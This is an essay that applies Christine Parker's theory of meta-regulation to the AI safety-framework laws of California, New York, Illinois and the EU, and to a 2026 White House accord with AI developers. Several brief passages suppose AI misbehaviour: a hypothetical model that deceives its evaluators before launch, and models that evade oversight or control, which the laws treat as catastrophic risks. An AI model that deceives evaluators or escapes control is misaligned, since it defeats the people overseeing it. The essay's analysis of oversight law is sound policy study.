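# Christine Parker's meta-regulation and the laws on AI developers' safety frameworks

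## Parker's idea and the AI laws it helps to explain

Meta-regulation is the regulation of a firm's self-regulation. The law requires a company to govern its own conduct, makes that effort visible and provides for judging whether it serves public aims. Christine Parker, a professor at Melbourne Law School, gave one of the fullest accounts of it in *The Open Corporation* (2002), which covers areas including consumer protection, sexual harassment and environmental compliance. The European Union and three American states have since passed laws requiring developers of the most capable AI models to set out how they handle severe risks and holding them accountable for what they write. Parker did not make the comparison with these laws herself; it is an inference from her work, which predates them.

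Parker starts from a problem that every business regulator faces, which is that outsiders cannot make a company's daily decisions for it. They are not present when a manager chooses between another month of testing and an earlier launch, and if they were, they would seldom know enough to choose well. The people who do make these decisions work for an organisation that the law itself sets up to make a profit. For this reason, Parker (2021), in *From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance*, calls the study of business compliance "inherently paradoxical". Regulation presupposes that an outside authority must threaten firms into good conduct, while compliance presupposes that firms can organise themselves to treat workers well or spare the environment, even when doing so costs them money in the short term.

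Under self-regulation, a firm sets, applies and checks its own rules of conduct. This addresses half of the difficulty, because the people who know the operation do the work, but the profit motive remains.

### Responsive regulation and its pyramid

Parker built on *Responsive Regulation*, a 1992 book by the American legal scholar Ian Ayres and the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite. They wanted to end what they called a "barren disputation" between people who thought corporations obey only tough sanctions and people who trusted persuasion. They proposed that regulators start with persuasion and escalate to harsher sanctions only when it fails. Before escalating, regulators should consider how effectively the firm is regulating itself.

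The proposal rests on the claim that a firm may fear fines, want the respect of its peers and feel a duty to obey the law all at once, and that these motives can conflict. An official who opens with threats may make the firm obey out of fear but weaken its sense of duty.

Ayres and Braithwaite arranged the regulator's options as a pyramid, which Parker draws with six levels. If an employer underpays staff, an official starts at the base with advice, persuasion and education, explaining what the law requires and how to fix the payroll. If nothing changes, she negotiates a settlement, such as a schedule of back pay. The third level is notices, warning letters and administrative penalties, the fourth is civil penalties, and the fifth is criminal prosecution. At the top, the state takes away the firm's licence to operate, which Parker calls "corporate capital punishment". If the employer repairs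 the harm and reforms, the official moves back down the pyramid. Ayres and Braithwaite want regulators to be able to forgive a record of wrongdoing once the firm cooperates.

This order should work better than any other for two reasons. First, a calculating firm can see what follows if it refuses to cooperate, so it has a selfish reason to start talking, and once it is talking, it will listen to appeals to conscience and reputation. Second, the firm sees punishment as more legitimate when officials have tried dialogue first, so a late fine does less damage to its willingness to obey. Both effects depend on credible heavy sanctions, without which a regulator has only the base of the pyramid. The tip exists only in industries where a firm needs a licence.

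The pyramid is the best-known part of the book, but Parker points out that it fills only one chapter. Another chapter argues for "tripartism", in which public interest groups take part in the dealings between regulator and firm. One reason is practical. In Parker's example, a celebrity chef's restaurant chain underpays its employees. The workplace regulator lacks the staff to audit every restaurant, and may lack the influence to make the chef care about his accounting systems. Employees and unions can expose the underpayment, then ask banks, investors, journalists and customers to withdraw their support until he fixes the systems. The other reason is democratic. When an agency and a company decide between themselves what compliance means, outsiders should be able to hold both to account.

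Parker acknowledges that many commentators think negotiated compliance invites corruption and capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. The criminologists Steve Tombs and David Whyte argue that it also depoliticizes real conflicts between business and the public. Tripartism is the theory's reply to these criticisms, but it works only as well as outsiders' actual access allows. A union, for example, cannot object to a settlement it never learns about. That weakness helps explain why Parker's version puts so much emphasis on openness.

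### Parker's meta-regulation and a thinner one

While Ayres and Braithwaite had focused on how officials should respond to firms, Parker asked what a large company must be like before it can respond to anyone. She used original fieldwork and a review of existing compliance research to try to identify the conditions under which corporate self-regulation works. She gave a central place to insiders such as environmental managers, in-house lawyers and compliance professionals, who can make responding to a complaint or meeting a legal duty part of the company's routine.

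Parker concluded that companies cannot manage self-regulation alone, so the state has to regulate their internal responsibility systems, and people outside the company must be able to influence those systems too. In what she calls an "open corporation", the state and the people affected by the firm's conduct can influence and contest its self-regulation. A firm's permeability is the degree to which outside values, complaints and demands reach and change its decisions. Parker traces self-regulation through three phases, from commitment through skills to settled practice, and argues that outside pressure can alter managers' decisions at each one. In the step she calls the "triple loop", firms evaluate and report on their self-regulation so that regulators can tell whether the law is achieving its aims. Her later writing includes a 2007 chapter on the law's role in corporate responsibility.

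Other scholars define meta-regulation much more narrowly. Cary Coglianese and Evan Mendelson, in a chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of Regulation* (2010), treat it as a regulator's deliberate effort to induce firms to regulate themselves. *What is meta-regulation?*, an undated page on a book's website, says the best-known meaning is probably a narrow one, in which a business develops its own rules or compliance approach and submits it to the regulator for approval. The page favours a broader meaning, closer to Parker's, in which activists and non-government organisations act as "civil regulators" and public reporting gives them information to act on.

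If a mining company writes a safety plan that an agency approves and nobody else ever sees, Coglianese and Mendelson could readily call that meta-regulation. Parker would find most of the substance missing, because no miner or neighbour can challenge the plan. She complains that scholars and regulators often reduce the idea to this relationship between one agency and one firm. Meta-regulation then becomes "merely meta-governance of risk management", in which the regulator manages the risk that the firm manages its risks badly.

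The thin definition has the advantage of describing a technique without building in a theory of democracy, so a researcher can ask whether the technique works before asking whether it is legitimate. Parker's definition is more demanding. She admits that it assumes strong governments, a strong civil society that pursues the public interest, and businesses able to do right when regulators push them, and she writes that these are often lacking. By 2021 she had also come to think that compliance scholars should look beyond single firms to whole markets, because ecological damage comes from how markets operate as well as from individual companies that break rules.

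A law that required an AI developer to write a risk policy and file it with an agency would count as meta-regulation in the thin sense as soon as it took effect. To decide whether it also counted in Parker's sense, one would have to find out who can challenge the policy and whether the state can judge it.

### Safety frameworks and four legal regimes

A safety framework is an AI developer's written policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. California's statute uses the term "frontier AI framework". A typical framework lists the dangers the company tracks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It also describes the tests that would show a model approaching a dangerous level of ability, and the safeguards the company intends to have in place by then. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are examples.

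Companies began writing these documents voluntarily, as a form of self-regulation, and a voluntary document can leave a company a good deal of discretion. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) examines how strongly the wording of OpenAI's policy binds the company, and concludes that the public cannot reliably depend on it to avoid harm. That finding concerns one version of one company's policy, so it is weak evidence about the whole industry. The paper also argues that even a company that dealt with every risk from its own systems could not stop a rival from deploying dangerous ones, and that without outside regulation developers may race to the bottom on safety. This argument applies more widely, and it resembles Parker's later worry about whole markets.

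Four legal regimes now bear on these frameworks:

| Regime | Who falls under it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations; the framework duty falls on those with annual revenue above $500 million | Since January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | From January 1, 2027 |
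| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | From the start of 2027; independent audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice for general-purpose AI | Providers of general-purpose AI models; extra duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations | Duties since August 2, 2025; the European Commission's enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 |

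The New York details come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), and the Illinois audit date comes from *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Unlike the statutes, the European code is voluntary. A provider can sign and follow it to show that it meets its duties under the EU AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter covers only models with systemic risk.

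### The federal accord of 2026

The United States government has taken another course. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball reports its terms in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies promise controls to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of their models (alignment is how far a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). They also promise to give oversight staff enough power to keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways. Outside parties are to evaluate the controls, and a board-level committee of independent members is to review internal progress reports.

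On paper, the agreement overlaps a good deal with what a meta-regulator would ask for, including people inside the firm with authority to act and outside auditors. It differs in what happens when a company falls short, because the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", though he did name the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. As Duball notes, he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which pursues companies for deceiving consumers and so is a natural candidate to act on a broken public promise.

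Officials have stayed involved, however. The September text gave no dates, but in early December the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the White House then published a timetable. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company committed to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and by the same date each company will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

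A government body sits roughly where a meta-regulator would, and it has persuaded six companies to accept deadlines. That persuasion counts as regulatory work at the base of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, but the accord provides none of the levels above it. Nothing announced so far obliges the task force to judge whether an audit was any good. In Parker's terms, the arrangement is best described as self-regulation with official encouragement.

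In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord in many ways a positive step and sees a path toward a self-regulation standard. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord a start. A later statute could build on it by attaching penalties to promises the companies have already made.

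An earlier federal effort was less open. In August 2026 the White House and several companies reviewed a separate, voluntary framework for vetting advanced models before release. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that officials did not plan to publish it and that only a select group of companies would know the details. Employees and outside researchers can hardly contest a procedure they are not allowed to read. By Parker's standard, that would be a serious defect even if the testing were excellent.

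### The term in AI governance research

Researchers on AI governance took up the vocabulary before the American laws passed, mostly from general works on regulation. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett and colleagues, 2024) classifies developers' voluntary efforts, including safety policies for extreme risks and industry associations such as the Frontier Model Forum, as self-regulation. It refers readers to several general studies for background, including Coglianese and Mendelson's chapter. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, 2024) lists two handbook chapters with "meta-regulation" in their titles, including the same Coglianese and Mendelson chapter. Both papers draw on these general works rather than on *The Open Corporation*.

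The route by which meta-regulation reached AI policy may have shaped the form it took there. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An arrangement in which a developer makes that argument and a regulator accepts or rejects it closely fits the thin definition of meta-regulation. Under Parker's definition, it would also matter who else may read the case and what happens when one of them objects.

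## What must happen inside the firm

A law that orders a company to govern itself relies on people inside the company to do it, and large organisations make that hard. Parker (2002), in *The potential for self-regulation*, reviews research on how corporate life separates people from their own values. An engineer who would never knowingly release a dangerous product may build one component of it, report to a manager with a deadline, and never see the release as her decision. Spender (2002), in *Book Review*, describes the difficulty Parker faces: the individuals in a company are a resource for integrity, but the institution has its own morality, which can overpower theirs.

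Parker thinks companies can overcome this by moving through her three phases: the commitment to respond, the acquisition of specialised skills and knowledge, and the "institutionalization of purpose". A company can stall at any of them.

### From commitment to settled practice

Senior managers have to commit to compliance, and they seldom do so unprompted. According to Parker (2002), in *Motivating top-management commitment to self-regulation*, they most often turn to compliance when an actual or potential crisis of publicity or litigation gets their attention. The compliance managers she interviewed for *Cultivating self-regulation leadership* (2002) also described managers being prompted by disasters at a parent company or a close competitor. A few firms respond by trying to become known as leaders in compliance, and others follow once a compliance system has become an ordinary part of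 doing business.

According to Spender, Parker holds, like Ayres and Braithwaite, that companies act from several motives at once. She adds that a habit of compliance can become so ingrained that nobody considers breaking the law. She finds it too simple to say, as a sceptic would, that companies just weigh the gain from breaking the law against the likely penalty, so that any commitment will last only as long as the threat.

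When this phase stalls, it is usually because management issues a statement of principle and does nothing more. In *Self-regulation methodology and social harmony* (2002), Parker notes that the first response to a crisis is often a general policy without specific steps, standards or incentives for the managers who would have to carry it out. Companies that had no system before the crisis rarely know how to act on their new commitment.

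In the second phase they acquire that knowledge, generally by setting up a compliance office or something like it. Outsiders can supply expertise as well as pressure. *Do Businesses Take Compliance Systems Seriously?* (Parker and Nielsen 2006) describes how the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) did both. When it settled a case, it almost always required the company to put a compliance programme in place. The ACCC also published a model programme with training modules, and in 1996 it helped set up a national association of compliance professionals.

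A company's development of skills can also stall when it buys only the cheapest part of them. Lawyers told the researchers that clients would pay for a training session but resisted an audit of how the business ran. One lawyer said clients wanted people to come in "as talking heads".

In the third phase, responsibility spreads from the compliance office to everyone's work. Parker (2002), in *The three strategies of 'permeability' in the open corporation*, says that responsible companies draw on employees' own values, let outsiders challenge decisions, and build routines for noticing problems and learning from them, rather than simply adding a compliance system to their existing management processes. At an AI developer, a product manager would plan a launch date around the safety tests, where previously she might have asked the safety team to sign off the night before. Parker expects regulators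 and stakeholders to keep up the pressure at this stage, because a company left alone can easily settle for adding a compliance system.

### The compliance professional's divided loyalty

Parker calls the people responsible for self-regulation inside a company a "linchpin" of all three phases. In *Model corporate citizens* (2002), she quotes Andrew Newton, a British compliance manager, on the dilemma they face. Compliance staff must work closely enough with the business to find lawful ways to achieve its aims, yet stay independent enough to recognise when there are none.

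Suppose that two weeks before a launch, the head of testing at an AI developer finds that the new model deceives its evaluators. She could look for a safeguard that lets the launch go ahead on time, which is roughly what Parker means by a "harmonizing" role. In a "political" role, she would take the disagreement over the launch to senior executives and make them debate it. Many compliance managers hope to harmonize, but Parker thinks this is often naive. Governments and top managers tend to hand the conflict between profit and responsibility to compliance staff and treat it as resolved. Parker wants compliance staff to use the conflict to start a debate inside the company and bring in outside views. When the business pushes back, the staff often have to choose between fighting, giving in and leaving the role.

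To fight with any chance of winning, they need power. The book therefore sets conditions for a self-regulation system, which Parker and Nielsen restate:

- A specialised compliance function has enough clout to set priorities, monitor conduct and receive complaints. The board oversees it, and problems can reach the top by a route that bypasses line managers.
- The company regularly evaluates whether its system works, and verifies the reports its own staff produce.
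- Managers and employees face swift discipline for misconduct and earn credit for good performance, in a way that respects their integrity and lets the company learn from mistakes.
- Outsiders can use the company's legal duties and voluntary standards to contest its decisions, at the least through a complaints system that spots patterns.

These conditions concern authority and incentives more than documents. A company could write an excellent policy and meet none of them.

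### What SB 53 makes a developer write

California's statute, as given in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten topics. The last column below matches these topics to Parker's phases. The statute does not use her terms, so the matching is an inference.

| What the framework must cover | What the developer decides | Nearest phase |
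|---|---|---|
| 1. Incorporating national and international standards and industry best practices | Which standards, and how closely to follow them | Skills |
| 2. Defining and assessing thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Where the thresholds lie and which tests to run | Skills |
| 3. Applying mitigations based on those assessments | Which safeguards, and how strong | Skills |
| 4. Reviewing assessments and safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company | Who reviews them, and which results stop the model | Settled practice |
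| 5. Using third parties to assess risks and safeguards | Whom to use and how much to show them | Skills |
| 6. Revisiting and updating the framework | What triggers an update, beyond a yearly review | Settled practice |
| 7. Securing unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | The level of security | Skills |
| 8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | How to detect them and who responds | Settled practice |
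| 9. Internal governance to ensure that all this happens | Offices, powers and reporting lines | Settled practice |
| 10. Managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including models that get around oversight | Tests, limits and monitoring | Settled practice |

The legislature did define the kind of harm that matters. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, certain serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. But the law does not specify how likely such an incident may become before a developer must stop. One company could address the second topic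 by setting its biological threshold at the point where a model helps a novice reproduce a known pathogen, and another by setting it at the point where a model helps an expert design a new one.

The ninth topic, which is one line long, comes closest to Parker's conditions. It does not require a chief risk officer, a board committee or anyone with the power to veto a release.

The duty to comply turns the company's own promises into legal obligations. If the company writes in its framework that no model ships until a named committee approves it, skipping the committee breaks the law. A cautious lawyer has a reason to prefer wording such as "may consider" a delay, which commits the company to very little. The company can also rewrite its promises, provided that it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change. It may not make materially false or misleading statements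 about its compliance, though statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice goes further than California's law. It commits signatories to define measurable risk tiers, whereas California only requires a company to describe how it approaches thresholds. It also commits them to assign responsibility for oversight, day-to-day risk management and internal assurance, and to give the people responsible adequate resources. That is much closer to Parker's first condition. New York's RAISE Act also requires a published framework. Its most obvious extra requirement is that developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, so they need staff who can recognise an incident quickly.

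A statute can compel the second of the three phases most easily. Legislators can require tests, written procedures and named officials, and an inspector can check that these exist. Legislators cannot order executives to care, although a law with penalties may create the kind of crisis that gets executives' attention. The duty to "implement" and "comply with" a framework extends into the third phase, but only as far as the company's own wording requires.

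### What developers had promised by the end of 2025

The frameworks' wording was weak just before the Californian duty took effect. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%.

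Most of the companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. None reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" that had no measurable meaning. For safeguards against losing control of a model, the companies mostly described research still to be done. They often reserved the right to act "as appropriate" on important decisions such as pausing development, without making clear who would decide.

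The governance results matter most for Parker's account. The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero, and only Anthropic documented a comparable position in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. A company that copied the best existing practice on every governance criterion would have scored 75%, compared with a median of 20%. This gap was wider than in any other area. Ignorance is a poor explanation for it, because companies can borrow governance arrangements from other industries, whereas some methods for analysing AI risk are still being developed.

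The grades measure what companies' documents say, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring involves judgment and that they checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were. Nuclear power is also a demanding standard for such a young field. Because the grading predates SB 53's duties, it serves as a baseline, but only repeating it with the same criteria could show whether the laws have improved the documents.

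Practice is harder to observe than wording. Suppose the head of testing in the earlier example wins her argument, and the company shelves the model because of what she found. Her test result would have reached people with the authority to stop a launch, and they would have acted on it, which is what Parker's third phase should look like from outside.

Even then, that evidence alone would not be enough to credit the law. A company has commercial reasons not to sell a model that deceives its users, and nobody could observe what it would have done without the law. Outsiders are also more likely to hear of an internal check that worked than of one that failed to stop a bad release at another company, because they might never learn that the failed check existed.

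### Cosmetic compliance

The most serious objection to Parker's programme is that companies will build whatever a regulator can see and leave the rest of the business unchanged. The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec called this "cosmetic compliance" in the title of a 2003 article. The sociologist Lauren Edelman and her colleagues argued in 1991 that organisations create symbolic structures as visible efforts to comply with law. Because such structures earn a company legitimacy whether or not they work, "they do not guarantee substantive change". Some critics go further and say a compliance system can help senior managers shift blame onto junior staff.

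An Australian price-fixing case shows how this can happen. Parker and Nielsen quote facts that the ACCC and members of a fire protection cartel agreed on. One member's parent company had introduced training manuals, seminars and a computer module. None of the three managers implicated in the cartel attended any training while the cartel was operating, and the company had no system to make sure they did. At another member, the corporate lawyer trained the Brisbane managers in late 1995. One manager stayed away and kept going to cartel meetings until May 1997, and those who attended the training told the lawyer nothing about their conduct.

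The same article has much broader evidence for the objection. Its survey was sent to 2,321 of Australia's largest businesses, and 999 (43%) replied. They answered yes-or-no questions about whether they had particular elements of a system for complying with competition and consumer law. Nearly half had no more than a quarter of the elements, and only 6.3% had more than three quarters.

| Element of the compliance system | Firms that had it |
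|---|---|
| Defined system for handling customer complaints | 91% |
| Written compliance policy | 45% |
| Regular compliance reports from managers | 26% |
| Systematic external audits for breaches | 17% |
| Compliance indicators for individual employees | 13% |
| Discipline of an employee for a breach in the past five years | 12% |

Complaints systems are common because angry customers cost firms money. The more demanding the other elements were, the fewer firms tended to have them. Parker and Nielsen call the overall picture "partial, symbolic and half-hearted".

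Parker replies that she never expected internal systems to work by themselves. In *Conclusion*, Parker (2002) describes her ideal as self-regulation that is "not purely self-regulation at all", because law and outside stakeholders take part in it. In her 2007 chapter, *Meta-regulation*, she adds that a law which lets companies avoid accountability in this way does not meet her criteria for meta-regulation. This second argument protects the theory a little too well, because no failure can count against meta-regulation if every failure is classed as something else.

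The survey partly supports the first argument. Firms that the ACCC had investigated for a breach had more of the training, accountability and discipline elements, even after controlling for size, industry and several measures of compliance culture. An order or agreement to adopt or review a programme made a further difference only to the hardest group of elements, performance measurement and discipline. A firm's awareness of the law consistently predicted which elements it had, but its managers' professed values did not. If the same holds for AI developers, a regulator need not wait for executives' values to improve.

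These findings call for caution because the firms described themselves, at a single point in time, and only 48 respondents reported that a case had ended with a requirement to adopt or review a programme. Lawyers also said that clients improved their programmes after an investigation as "a strategy in minimising the penalty", and changes made for that reason might be cosmetic. However, firms with more elements also reported better day-to-day compliance management, and those with better management reported better compliance. The evidence supports Parker's claim that pressure deepens internal systems, but it is much weaker on whether deeper systems prevent harm.

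*Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), by the economist Lori Bennear, comes closer to answering that question. In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted laws that required manufacturing plants to review their processes and plan how to reduce toxic pollution, but did not prescribe the methods or the result. Massachusetts, for example, did not require plants to carry out their plans. Bennear used data on just over 31,000 plants to compare those under such laws with the rest. Plants that had to plan cut their toxic releases by more and were more likely to take steps to reduce pollution at its source.

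So compelled planning can change conduct even when the state leaves the content to the firm. This is encouraging for SB 53, which goes further than Massachusetts did by requiring developers to comply with their frameworks. But Bennear could count pounds of chemicals, because plants already had to report their releases to a federal inventory. Plant managers could see the same figures and could often save money by wasting less. AI developers' frameworks concern catastrophes that have mostly not happened, and neither developers nor anyone else has a comparable number for judging whether a plan is working.

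## How outsiders can see and contest what the firm does

When nobody can measure whether a safety plan works, outsiders have to judge the reasoning behind it, and they can do that only if the company gives them access to it. Parker's idea of permeability concerns how far their values and complaints then influence the company. Parker leaves managers in charge but asks them to report to stakeholders on how the company regulates itself, consult them, and give people affected by the company's power a way to challenge its decisions.

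The model comes from the political philosopher Philip Pettit. In Pettit's "contestatory" democracy, Spender explains, a decision is legitimate if people can contest it afterwards, in forums and through procedures acceptable to everyone concerned. For example, a chemical company can choose a solvent without holding a vote in the nearby town, but if residents fall ill, they must be able to make the company defend its choice before someone they have reason to trust.

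### Why Parker thinks closed self-regulation fails

Parker argues for involving outsiders partly because they make regulation more effective. In one of her examples, a regulator cannot impose a fine heavy enough to deter a large, profitable company from fixing prices, but it can publicise the offence and expect other firms in the industry, rating agencies and consumer groups to penalise the company too. Neighbours and activists can also report problems in places inspectors seldom visit. Parker argues that if enough influential people expect compliance, managers come to see it as right in itself and stop weighing whether it benefits the firm.

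Outside pressure often fails too. Parker observes that community action may never get through the "corporate shell" to affect how a company governs itself. After a boycott, for example, the public relations department may apologise while the purchasing department carries on as before. She therefore wants the law to help bring stakeholders' values into management and, where necessary, to force companies to let them in.

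Her other argument is democratic. Laws leave grey areas where companies decide for themselves what a duty means and which values to follow. An AI developer that decides how much risk of a biological attack is tolerable is deciding for people who never agreed to bear that risk. Even if it chose well, those people would have had no chance to contest the choice.

The democratic argument applies to AI more easily than the effectiveness argument does. Companies listen to angry customers for commercial reasons, but the people harmed by an AI catastrophe may never have been the developer's customers, and they would have nothing to complain about until it happened. Employees, scientists and journalists would have to object on their behalf.

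Parker's book also proposes legally requiring companies above a certain size to adopt "access to justice plans" that give real rights to people with legitimate complaints. Judges could review a plan, but they would send a defective one back for the company to fix in its own way. The law would also keep a company's self-evaluations out of litigation, much as it protects advice from a lawyer.

Spender finds both the limited review and the secrecy "a little dangerous", because they stop courts from ruling on people's substantive rights and create stores of information that no judge can examine. Secrecy can encourage internal audits, since a company that expects opponents to read an audit has a reason not to commission one. But it also disadvantages the people Parker wants to empower. An injured worker might learn that the company had studied the hazard and still be unable to see the study.

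### The argument of the 2007 chapter

Parker took up the law's role again in her 2007 chapter, "Meta-Regulation: Legal Accountability for Corporate Social Responsibility". It addresses a puzzle. If corporate social responsibility means doing more than the law requires, how can the law hold a company accountable for it? *Corporate Social Responsibility Juridification and Globalization* (2015) calls this an "inescapable" dilemma. Parker's answer can be set out in four steps:

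1. The law can hold a company accountable for taking responsibility without listing every responsible act. It might require a factory owner to find out whom the factory harms and to act on the findings.
2. To do this, the law has to reach inside the company and make it put itself through a process of working out and meeting its responsibilities.
3. That process must aim at socially responsible outcomes. A review that asked only how to protect the company's reputation would not qualify, however thorough it was.
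4. The law must adequately recognise the procedural and substantive rights of customers, employees, local communities and other stakeholders.

Parker's fourth step needs both procedural rights, such as a right to see information or to have a complaint heard, and substantive rights, such as a right to a safe workplace. Without substantive rights, a company could hear every complaint and change nothing, while a worker who had a right to safety but no procedure for asserting it could do little with that right. Parker says that partial examples of such law exist, but that it may have little to do with most of what businesses and governments now call corporate social responsibility.

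### Whether her reply answers the critics

The chapter also considers an objection that applies even to sincere companies. Critics say that a law focused on internal governance lets business avoid the conflict between self-interest and social values, and so avoid accountability. A developer could do a good job of assessing a dangerous model, documenting its safeguards and training its staff without anyone asking whether it should give up the model.

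Tombs and Whyte make a similar point about British health and safety law, arguing that negotiated compliance depoliticizes conflict. Workers may believe that nobody should have to do a certain job, while the inspector and the manager discuss a timetable for making it somewhat less dangerous.

Parker replies that a law which lets business avoid accountability fails her criteria. If this is meant to defend meta-regulation's record, it excludes the failures by definition. Her criteria work better as a test for legislation, because anyone can read a statute before a disaster happens and check whether it gives an employee or a neighbour the right to contest the company's decisions.

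But the critics also predict that legislatures will regulate internal process and leave the conflict alone. Parker's reply does not address that prediction, and her later work gives it some support. In 2021 she complained that meta-regulation had shrunk to dealings between one regulator and one company, and she attributed this partly to ideas about what the rule of law requires and partly to a fear of interfering "too much" in markets.

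Her reply also doesn't answer part of Tombs and Whyte's charge. Stakeholder rights bring a conflict into the open only if people can use them to challenge the decision itself. If people can only get a judge to send the plan back to the company, the workers in the example might win a better timetable and still have to do the job.

### What California makes developers publish

California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report, in addition to the safety framework, by the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. According to AGORA's copy of the statute, every such developer must state the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use, and must provide a way for people to contact the company.

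Large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, describe how much outside evaluators were involved, and list the other steps they took to follow their frameworks. They may put all of this in a system card, which developers commonly publish alongside a model.

A summary may not give a scientist enough information to check a result. She might read that a model stayed below the developer's biological threshold but not learn which tests the developer ran or how hard it tried to make the model succeed. The developer also has to publish a report only when it makes a model available to third parties. If only its own staff use the model, the public gets no report, and the developer sends summaries of any risk assessments to the state in confidence.

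Companies may redact what they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could be dangerous. Companies must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years, so a later investigator can examine it. But the company first decides what to redact, and the statute gives readers no procedure for contesting that decision.

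Commentators disagree about how much publishing all this information will achieve. In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) describe a flexible law whose requirements companies can fill in as they establish best practices, and they see it as a possible model for other governments. Singer was a lead writer of the state-commissioned report that the law draws on, so he is not a neutral judge of it.

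Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* is much more sceptical. It notes that financial disclosure did not prevent the 2008 crash and that nutrition labels have not solved obesity. These examples show that disclosure can be insufficient, not that it does nothing. The comparison with SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, is more telling. That bill would have prohibited developers from deploying models that failed defined safety tests. Under SB 53, a reader who learns that a company released a model despite bad test results has found a breach of the law only if the company's own framework ruled out the release.

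### Who can challenge a weak framework

The table below compares SB 53 with the three things Parker asks of companies in their dealings with stakeholders. The comparison is an inference from the two texts.

| What Parker asks for | What SB 53 provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting to stakeholders | Public frameworks and transparency reports | Redacted passages, and reports on models used only inside the company |
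| Consulting them | A way to contact the developer | A duty to reply, or to consult anyone about the framework |
| Letting them challenge decisions | A way for the public to report critical safety incidents to the state | A duty on the state to review those reports, and a right for outsiders to sue over a framework |

Only California's Attorney General can sue for the law's civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. Stanford Law School points out that injured people cannot sue under the law, and that the Attorney General must weigh AI cases against cases on consumer protection, antitrust, civil rights and many other matters.

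Even a willing Attorney General would find it hard to act against a framework merely because it was weak. The law penalises a large developer for failing to publish a compliant document or for breaking its own framework, but a vague document that covered all ten required topics would probably comply.

A biologist who thinks a company has set its danger threshold too high can write to the company, a newspaper or her legislator, but she has no forum in which the company must answer her. This is better than the closed relationship Parker complained about in 2021, because the biologist can at least read the framework. It still does not meet the criteria in the 2007 chapter, which require that she have rights as well as information.

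### Employees who speak out

Employees can know things that no published report contains. SB 53 gives its special protection to a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against such a person for disclosing information to any of the following:

- the Attorney General;
- a federal authority;
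- someone with authority over the employee;
- another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem.

The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a violation of the AI law, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. Journalists and outside evaluators are not on the list of recipients.

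Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The statute's text supports the point about eligibility, since a product engineer with no safety duties who discovers a dangerous result is not a covered employee. The law does preserve her right to report violations under section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower provision. But a company can lawfully write a weak framework, so it may create a serious danger without committing a violation for her to report.

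Covered employees receive some real protection, so "illusion" is too strong a word. If one of them sues and shows that a protected disclosure probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. She can ask for an injunction while the case continues, and the judge must consider whether her treatment would frighten other covered employees into silence. If she wins, the court may award her legal fees.

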